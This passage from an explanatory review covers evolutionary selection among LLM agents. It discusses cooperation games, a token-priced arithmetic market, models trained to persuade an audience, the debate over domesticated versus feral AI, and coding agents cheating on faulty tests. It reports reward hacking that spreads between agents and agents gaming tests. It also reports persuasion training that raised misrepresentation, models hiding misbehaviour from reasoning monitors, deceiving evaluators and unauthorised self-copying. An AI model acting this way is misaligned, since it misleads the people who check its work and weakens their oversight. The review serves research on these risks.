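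|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If payoffs had no influence, random changes would keep the Collective share at about 50% on average. Selection therefore worked against Collective users in every setting except the common pool game with groups of four, and it did so far more strongly in the large groups. The 23% welfare in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed.

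The choice of model mattered as well as the attitude. In groups of 64, Selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them Selfish. Welfare was still 91%, because Gemini's Selfish strategies harvest sustainably enough in small groups. But even a group of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies reached only about 50%. A user's choice of attitude therefore doesn't fully determine how the agent will behave, and a developer who tests a model in small groups may miss how it behaves in large ones.

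An earlier version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, from February 2026, reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The later version compares three current models and no older ones, so the figures above neither support nor contradict that claim.

### Why small groups protect cooperators

Most studies of language-model groups keep the group size fixed, as Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. The three games show several ways group size can matter.

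Part of the effect comes from the payoffs. Willis and colleagues doubled contributions to the public good at every group size, so a contributor in a group of *n* gets back 2/*n* of each unit it puts in. Its net loss per unit is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Agents in larger groups therefore lose more by contributing, as well as having more partners.

The common pool game changes in a similar way. If one player in a group of four always takes the larger amount while the others show restraint, the stock shrinks quickly. Over 20 rounds the greedy player collects about 46 units, not much more than the 40 it would have earned with restraint. In a group of 64, one greedy player barely reduces the stock and collects about 79.

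Conditional cooperation is also easier in small groups. Suppose some users in the public goods game have strict agents, which contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the round before, while all other agents never contribute. In a group of four strict agents, each earns 40. An agent that never contributes earns 21.5 when grouped with three strict ones, because they stop after the first round. A strict agent with at least one non-strict partner loses half a unit by contributing in the first round and then stops. Under random grouping, strict agents therefore earn more on average than agents that never contribute once about 30% of users have strict agents. In groups of 64, the threshold is about 95%, because a single free-rider among the other 63 is enough to end cooperation.

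More lenient agents would tolerate a few free-riders, but that would reward free-riding. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies were on average closest to a strict rule of cooperating only if all three other players had. They were also the most common Collective type in the groups of four, at 17% of users, compared with 13% for Claude's and 9% for GPT's.

Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of Collective users in small groups to group selection, in which groups that happen to consist entirely of cooperators do so well that others copy their members. They expected this to depend partly on luck, because a user who plays only four games per generation may land in unusually good groups. But when they raised the number of games to 16, which evens out the luck, the Collective shares barely changed, at 40%, 19% and 54%, so luck is probably not the main reason Collective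 users survive. The calculation for strict agents doesn't depend on luck either, since being strict can be advantageous on average.

Small groups helped least in the collective risk game. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 and adds 2 back only if the group needs exactly one more contributor. A player therefore gains on average only if the chance of being decisive is above 50%. In a group of four, if the other three members decide independently and with the same probability of contributing, that chance is at most about 44%. Willis and colleagues add that Collective strategies contribute more often than the group needs, so others can free-ride without causing the disaster.

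In all these cases the benefit goes to group members, so a small group would not protect an agent that reports a faulty test to help its user.

### Small groups in a large population

The number of agents that play together can differ from the number that users compare and copy. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the playing group at six agents and varied how many agents users compared and copied. Their October 2026 experiment uses another version of the collective risk game. Players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability.

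In this game, language models made every decision as they played rather than writing a program in advance. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of 20 units at every level of risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 gave far more than necessary. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six copies of it playing together never reached the target at moderate or high risk.

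Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would win if agents copied better-earning ones under the Fermi rule. Within one game, whoever contributes less always earns at least as much as the others, because all players face the same catastrophe. Qwen therefore did best when the whole population was a single group of six. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, the groups that selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random.

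In a population of 30, split at random into groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over completely at risks of 50% and 90%. At 90%, agents in all-Gemini groups earned 20 each. Groups with one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents often failed because the Qwen agent's contribution was missing, and the Qwen agent earned an average of 9.5 while its partners earned 9.2. Qwen therefore has a slight advantage in a population of six, where this is the only group. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, Gemini agents average about 18 because most of them are in other groups. Selection switched from favouring Qwen to favouring Gemini at a population of only seven or eight.

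Dense networks hinder cooperators in the donation game for a similar reason: an agent's partners are also its main rivals. Cooperators thus do best in small groups within a much larger population of potential role models. Huynh and colleagues also cite a consistent result from a June 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

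Which model wins depends on the strength of selection, the candidate models and possibly the wording of the prompt. Under much weaker selection (β = 0.1), no model dominated the population of six, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at moderate and high risk. Luna also won in the population of 30 at those risks when Gemini was excluded. Huynh and colleagues calculated selection from a single prompt that contained two hints at an equal split. Without those hints, Qwen contributed 35 units instead of 18 in games with copies of itself, so it might no longer have undercut the others, and selection might have favoured a different model.

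At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in the population of 30, but missing the target matters much less there. With a 10% risk, the group does best if nobody contributes. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could help nobody. These models' apparent cooperation may be partly a habit of contributing an equal share, and selection then favours whichever habit suits the game.

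### Pairs, and agents that read each other's code

Cooperation has fared better in two-player games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four recent models with a method that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma repeated 1,000 times. A population of 12 agents, four of each type, then evolved until one type had taken over.

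Aggressive strategies started with a third of the population but took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral ones led narrowly in the other two. When Zúñiga Bolívar flipped 10% of moves at random and started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs, around the 67% expected by chance.

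Zúñiga Bolívar does not explain why this differs from the results with hundreds of users. Group size probably explains part of the difference. In a pair, an agent can retaliate against a defector alone, but in an anonymous group of 64 it can punish a free-rider only by ceasing to contribute, which hurts everyone. The pairs also played for 1,000 rounds instead of 20, which gives retaliation more time to work.

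Agents might cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other's strategies before playing. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 submit programs that could read the opponent's code. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how the three types would spread in a large, well-mixed population in which types with above-average payoffs become more common.

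In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types could each persist once they were common, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that are worth more to their opponent, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that simple reciprocal strategies protect cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, and that equivalents for the Coin Game are harder to write. Being able to read code was evidently not enough to protect cooperation in the Coin Game. The programs read their opponent's code mostly in the first round of submissions and relied more on the history of play after that.

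### How far the simulated users resemble real ones

Willis and colleagues describe their results as an indication of risk, not a forecast, and list several simplifications. Limiting players to two actions is probably the least important of these, because cooperation still failed under some conditions when Huynh and colleagues allowed three levels of contribution and when Vallinder and Hughes allowed any amount.

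Anonymity matters more. Agents in the donor game could see part of a recipient's record, and cooperation among Claude agents weakened when they saw less of it. If a group of 64 could identify and exclude free-riders, Collective users might do much better. The results for large groups therefore apply best where agents affect each other without knowing who is responsible. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity, which slows down for everyone if too many send requests freely.

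Real users may also stay with a familiar brand, or put up with a somewhat worse assistant to avoid switching. Both habits would slow selection, and small differences in payoff might stop mattering altogether. Loyal users could keep some Collective agents in the population, but they wouldn't necessarily win over anyone else, just as permanently safe teams hardly influenced the rest in the well-mixed version of the AI race.

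The simulated users respond only to how their payoffs compare with a peer's. In the groups of 64, nearly everyone ends up badly off, so a user has few better-off peers to copy. Real users might notice that the shared service had become worse for everyone and demand rules for its use, a response that payoff-biased copying can't represent.

The assumption that users copy anyone in the population at random could bias the results in either direction. Copying from one's own partners can help cooperators, as in the donation game on a graph. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents on several networks and let their prompts evolve for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, though its stability depended heavily on the network. But if users compare themselves only with the few others in their own group, as in Huynh and colleagues' population of six, the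 agent that contributes least looks like the best one to copy, even while it causes the whole group to fail.

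## Selection in a simulated market and the dispute over evolving AI

Vallinder and Hughes told their agents the rules of the donor game, so the agents could plan their play. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues prevented such planning. No agent knew the market's payment rules or that agents could go bankrupt, and none received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. Any change in behaviour therefore had to come from selection, a bias in how the model rewrote prompts, or chance.

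### Two markets for arithmetic

In each round, all 20 agents were given the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents were charged 1 unit for every token they wrote. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a language model's output, and AI companies commonly bill by them.

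An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and Claude, the model behind all the agents, rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors for its replacement. Pilgrim and colleagues ran both markets and the version with random survival ten times each, with these average results:

| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
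|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in both markets, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. To avoid bankruptcy indefinitely, an agent had to answer at least 80% of problems correctly in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. By the last round, the average agent met the accuracy requirement in the first market but not the token limit in the second.

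Without selection, accuracy rose from 37% to 67%, but the runs varied so much that the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). The rise could still be real, since Claude may tend to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrites a prompt. The fair baseline for both markets is therefore 67% rather than 37%, and final accuracy in each differed significantly from it. The longer answers in the first market did not differ significantly in length from those without selection, so rewriting alone could account for them.

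### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. This happened because the agents multiplied large numbers more reliably when they wrote out their working, which used more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong without selection, at 0.78, so it comes from the model rather than the market. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

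An equation that George Price published in 1972 shows how this works. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as a starting point for a model of AI evolution. Let *z* be any trait, *f* the number of copies an agent leaves, and *f̄* the average of *f* over the population. Then

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* during copying

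The first term, a covariance, is negative whenever agents with more of the trait leave fewer copies, whatever the reason. Suppose half the agents are careful and leave an average of 0.8 copies each, while the other half are terse and leave 1.2. The careful share falls from 50% to 40% in one generation, even if the only selection is for a low bill. The second term covers changes made during copying. If one in ten copies of a terse prompt comes out careful, the careful share recovers to 46%. Running the market without selection measures this second term alone.

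The surviving prompts differed in the same way. Those in the accuracy market contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Much safe behaviour also uses tokens. An agent may check what a file contains before deleting it, explain its reasoning so that a person can review it, or write a report on a faulty test. An operator who keeps the cheapest agents could select against these habits without meaning to. But the experiment measured only arithmetic, and a charge on tokens alone would not select against all safe behaviour. Declining a harmful request, for example, usually takes fewer tokens than carrying it out.

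Fining errors as well as charging for tokens could protect careful agents, provided somebody notices the errors. If the final averages from the two markets represent two types of agent, the careful type uses 283 more tokens per answer but makes 84 fewer errors per 100 answers, so it is more profitable once the fine exceeds about 337 units. If customers notice only one error in ten, the fine has to be ten times as high. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market with both charges as a follow-up experiment.

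Selection in the token market also removed most of the variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founding agent. The leading family made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 47% in the accuracy market and 32% without selection. The version without selection replaced just as many agents, so turnover doesn't explain the difference. When one family takes over, features of its founder's prompt that are unrelated to cost can spread with it.

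The experiment was deliberately simple, with one model and one task. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings after a pilot run. The agents did not trade or communicate, and every replacement came from the same five leaders, so the experiment cannot show how a sparser copying graph would change the result.

### Models trained to win an audience

Selection can also act on a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. A simulated audience of 20 personas, all run by GPT-4o mini, chose between them, and the winning message became training data. A second method also trained the models to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

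El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, look for harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and stories. Their abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different training method, so the table below shows only results from the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
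|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both methods and all five kinds of harm, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Both exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

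Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. But success with the audience may not explain all of the added harm, because Qwen's pitches became noticeably less accurate while winning hardly any more sales. Training a model on randomly chosen messages, like Pilgrim and colleagues' version without selection, would show how much of the change comes from training of any kind.

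The audience in this experiment decided which messages the model would learn from, but it saw only the messages and could not check them against the original product descriptions. An invented detail could therefore win a sale as easily as a true one.

### Natural selection or breeding?

In both experiments, people set the rules of selection and ran the software that did the copying. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a process resembles natural evolution closely enough to be dangerous in the same way.

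In the influential paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will come to meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential success, and that competition will then favour selfish systems. On this view, selfish systems can spread without any company wanting them, as long as companies keep adopting whatever helps them compete.

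The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a more conditional warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to Stuff South Africa, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, but they doubt that such control will last. Their main recommendation, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that humans must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

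The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They compare AI to domestic animals. Wild animals became selfish and aggressive because those traits helped them reproduce, whereas breeders decide which dogs reproduce and select against biting. According to an essay in Human Progress, the test of domestication is who controls reproduction, and breeders who want aggression can select for it, as with pit bulls. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want AI that is helpful and obedient, so Boudry and Friederich expect selection to favour those traits. They agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

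Boudry continued the argument in a 2026 letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and in a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes Müller and colleagues' objections at length. One objection is that nobody is in overall charge, because anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights. Even if its developer selects for docility, later users may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced dog breeds, and that breeders with different tastes make AI less likely to converge on a single dangerous type. If some people breed AI for harmful purposes, he attributes the harm to their intentions, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive.

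Müller and colleagues also object that breeders select animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as the taste of their milk, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example is limited because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes and runs code has more ways to escape supervision as it becomes more capable.

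The same evidence can fit both descriptions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that do well on programming tests become the parents of further versions. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it breeding because people chose the tests.

They also disagree about what would happen if control failed. Müller and colleagues compare trying to eradicate feral AI to using antibiotics, because any measure that is less than fully effective leaves the most resistant strains to multiply. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders.

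### Who decides what to copy, and what they can observe

Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close current systems are to escaping human selection, which depends on who decides what to copy and what those people can observe when they decide.

On the first question, current practice mostly fits Boudry's description. Developers choose which models to train and release, and operators and users choose which ones to run. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. These experiments show that the systems can copy themselves, but not that unsupervised copies are already competing outside the laboratory. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators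 can't act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

On the second question, Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. But breeders could see whether a dog bit people, whereas testers can miss a rare AI failure. Suppose an AI system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing no failure, while a million users who each give it one task a day would see about ten failures daily.

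Deception would make outward behaviour an even less reliable guide. Müller and colleagues say that it already occurs and could give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry thinks that current models only appear deceptive, because they continue stories as human authors would. He adds that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future spread, and that developers train such behaviour away. El and Zou's results count against part of this argument. In their setup, a misleading pitch that won became training data, so a successful deception could affect how the next version of the model behaved. The developers could remove the tendency only if they checked the pitches against the facts, as El and Zou did.

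Both experiments count as domestication by Boudry's definition, and unwanted behaviour still spread. He explains harmful breeding by saying that someone intended the harm or the profit from it, which doesn't fit the token market well. An operator there could want correct answers but choose agents only by their bill, and end up with agents that are wrong 90% of the time. Domestication protects a safe trait only if the people choosing can detect it and take it into account.

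Such harm can also arise without selfish AI. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also warn about AI evolution in their 2026 article, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The token market is consistent with their position, since its agents had no interests to pursue and did not know they were competing. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models lack the drive for self-preservation that evolution gave living things. That may be a good reason not to expect them to seek power, but the token market limits how reassuring it is, because selection can make a population of agents useless or misleading without any such drive.

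### How accurate human choice has to be

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, state both questions mathematically. They model lineages of AI systems, such as all the copies of one model family. An "aligned" copy spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on making more copies. If the service benefits people in general, and richer societies then run more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as aligned ones without spending anything on the service. Safe acts that benefit only outsiders face the same problem in the donation game.

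People can change this by rewarding aligned copies in particular. In the model, an aligned copy receives their support with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 50%, people are guessing. The difference between the two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. If support is worth a fraction *B* of a copy's normal resources, selection favours a fully aligned population when

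*rB* ≥ *c*

With a cost of 10%, a reward of 10% is enough if people never make mistakes. The reward has to be 20% if they are right 75% of the time, and 100% if they are right 55% of the time.

Some alignment can survive with no rewards at all if people help AI systems recover from disasters. In each generation, with probability *p*, a shared failure such as a flaw in the weights or a loss of power hits every copy in a lineage. People then restore some copies, favouring those they judge to be aligned. A lineage that never helps people grows fastest in normal times, but may lose nearly everything in a disaster, and fast growth before then can't make up for that. The lineage that grows most in the long run therefore contains a mixture, in which the aligned share is

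*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*

Here *a* is the capacity of AI systems to restore themselves and *h* is the human capacity to restore them. A result below zero means no alignment, and one above 1 means full alignment. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the effect of help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, and the third the effect of AI systems needing less help. With a 5% chance of disaster and a cost of 10%, the formula gives these shares:

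| How often people judge correctly | Aligned share if AI cannot restore itself | Aligned share if its own capacity is a fifth of the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 95% | 45% | 24% |
| 85% | 30% | 3% |
| 75% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

Alignment therefore disappears even when people still judge much better than chance. It also disappears under perfect judgement if AI systems can restore themselves about half as well as people can restore them. This supports Müller and colleagues' concern that control could be lost gradually, before AI systems reproduce entirely on their own. But the model also supports Boudry, because people can sustain a trait that disadvantages its holder if they choose accurately and AI systems depend on them.

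Lo and Zhao find that people may not keep choosing AI systems accurately. Evaluating the systems takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who make the effort do worse than those who don't. Careful evaluation can persist only if evaluators keep some of the benefit for themselves and enough people already take part. An increase in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect because it spreads a fixed amount of human help over more copies.

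### When choice rewards the appearance of safety

In Lo and Zhao's model, harsher penalties can make up for people's poor judgement only up to a point. A penalty for copies that seem self-directed has to be strong enough to make self-direction unprofitable, but if it is too strong, looking aligned or evading the evaluators becomes more profitable than being aligned. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

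Harris reaches a related conclusion for AI systems that design their own successors. In Harris's model, people control only how much computing power each design receives. If a design's share depends on its real capability plus its success at deceiving evaluators, selection favours both. For instance, a design with a capability of 6 and a deception score of 3 beats an honest one with a capability of 8, which would win if only capability counted. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

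Objective tests remove one source of error, but not all. Token count is an objective measure, yet selecting on it ruined accuracy. An automatic checker with a faulty test is also objective, but it passes the agent that cheats. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao show that when a test measures the wrong thing, agents that try more variations of themselves only reach the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but may be slow.

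How often people reward safe conduct also matters. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage follows the rule in 20% of its choices, matching how often the environment rewards it. The match is exact because reproduction in the model is all-or-nothing. If the environment never rewards the rule, the fastest-growing lineage never follows it.

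Agents in the model can also learn from experience how often to follow the rule, and later training can undo what they have learned. For example, an agent that simply counts rewards and has seen people reward good conduct 100 times would break the rule a fifth of the time after 25 further rewards for task completion alone, and half the time after about 100. Brennan and colleagues therefore also consider building some rules in as absolute prohibitions. Later experience cannot weaken these, which also means it cannot correct a rule that turns out to be wrong.

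## Rule-breaking in networks of coding agents

Brennan and colleagues considered absolute prohibitions because experience can weaken anything an agent has to learn. Coding agents often have a weaker prohibition, a line in their instructions, which competes with everything else they read, including their teammates' work. Vaid gave every agent a rule against cheating on tests and then showed many of them a teammate that had broken it.

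Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Each working session counts as one agent, and an agent that works for several rounds counts once per round. About four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

### The faulty test and the shared record

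Vaid took the programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a collection built to measure cheating. *ImpossibleBench* alters ordinary exercises so that a test contradicts the written specification. A correct program therefore fails, and an agent can pass only by cheating.

How often a model cheats on such problems when working alone depends heavily on the task and the instructions. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of repairs to large software projects, but on only 2.9% of short exercises with the same kind of fault. On a version of the short exercises with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under strict ones. Letting models stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating on the large projects, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

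Vaid told agents not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the faulty test or aborted and reported it. In most experiments, the only consequence was that its work did not get the "accepted" label, which an automatic check gave to any work that passed the visible tests.

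In the team experiments, each agent could also open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". This record determines the copying graph. The label on an agent's code doesn't depend on what other agents do, so the network can affect their behaviour only through what they read.

### From one cheat to a whole team

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. If agents cheat independently at that rate, a team of four has an 80% chance of at least one member cheating in the first round, and a team of 16 is almost certain to have one. Everyone on the team can see that cheat from then on. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that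 saw only honest work.

To find out what in the record caused this, Vaid planted a real cheater's code in new records and changed one feature at a time. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". The "rejected" label was a weak deterrent partly because honest code fails the faulty test and gets the same label, so an agent that compared results would have no reason to prefer honest code. Agents could also run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat passed.

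In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. A worker agent then saw the cheat and the reviewer's decision. The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers (34%) still went on to cheat.

Copying also fell when an accepted record included an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests hidden from agents, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

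### Networks of 256 agents

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent had six neighbours. Some networks were clustered (triangular lattices) and the rest were random. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which either stayed silent or posted warnings. The other 191 agents were live and worked for four rounds.

On the first problem, cheating in the silent networks rose from 11% to 30%. The planted cheater can't have caused most of the initial 11%, because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the live agents. Others evidently cheated on their own, and cheating then spread from several places. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

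These two rates roughly reproduce the growth in cheating. Suppose an agent cheats with probability 44% if at least one neighbour cheated in the previous round, and 2% otherwise. With 11% of live agents cheating and neighbours placed at random, about 42% of agents have a cheating neighbour, so about 20% cheat in the next round. The same calculation gives 28% in the third round and 34% in the fourth, and the random networks did reach 34%. Some agreement is expected because the 44% comes from the same experiment, but it suggests that cheating spread much like a simple contagion, in which one cheating neighbour can be enough to pass the behaviour on.

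The clustered networks reached only 26%. In a lattice, cheaters tend to gather in patches and share many of their neighbours, so each new cheater exposes fewer previously unexposed agents. But the difference could easily be due to chance. Judging by the session counts, there were four silent networks on this problem, presumably two of each kind. Even if both random networks had more cheating than both clustered ones, chance alone would produce that order one time in six.

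*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite for beliefs, which spread further on clustered networks. They spread like a complex contagion, in which support from several sources matters. The difference may arise because an agent can confirm for itself that a cheat passes the test, but relies on support from other agents for a claim it can't check.

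When the planted honest agents, which made up a quarter of each network, posted warnings, cheating on the first problem stayed at 12%. If Vaid placed these agents at random, about 82% of live agents had at least one as a neighbour, so most could get a warning directly.

On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although these networks also had a planted cheater. Whether cheating spreads at all can therefore depend on the problem. The number of sessions suggests that this was a separate set of four networks, so the result doesn't show that agents gave up a habit they had acquired on the first problem. The rise from 11% to 30% comes from the first problem alone, while most of Vaid's smaller experiments covered 14. If the 2% figure for agents without a cheating neighbour includes the second problem, the effect of a neighbour looks larger than it was on the first.

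### How long the habit lasts

The better evidence on persistence comes from the two experiments in which agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat had a cheating rate on the new problem 38 points higher than those that had not, a difference far too large to be chance.

When a fresh agent had only its predecessor's notes, the difference was 7 points. With 168 agents per condition, a rough 95% interval runs from 3 points in the opposite direction to 17 points in the expected one. Passing on notes may therefore spread no cheating, or enough to matter over many handovers. In both experiments, 32% of agents that started with an empty record cheated on the new problem, so some agents cheat even without the influence of teammates.

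### Cheats learned in training

In Vaid's experiments, agents began to cheat without any training to do so. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead used agents that had learned to cheat during training. They trained small open-weight models on documents about how the testing software works, then rewarded them for passing an automatic check with known weaknesses. All the models learned to pass the check without solving the problem. The researchers then placed two of them, one built on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and one on Gemma 3 12B, in mixed teams as sources of cheating.

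Fourteen other models saw code that a source had written for different problems and that had passed the check, then wrote their own solutions to a new problem. A stricter check, which the known cheats could not pass, showed whether solutions that passed the first check were genuine. The table gives results for the closed-weight models after ten examples from the Qwen source. The last column covers only cases where a first attempt failed and the model could retry after seeing the test results.

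| Model | First attempts that cheated | Failed cases in which the model later cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

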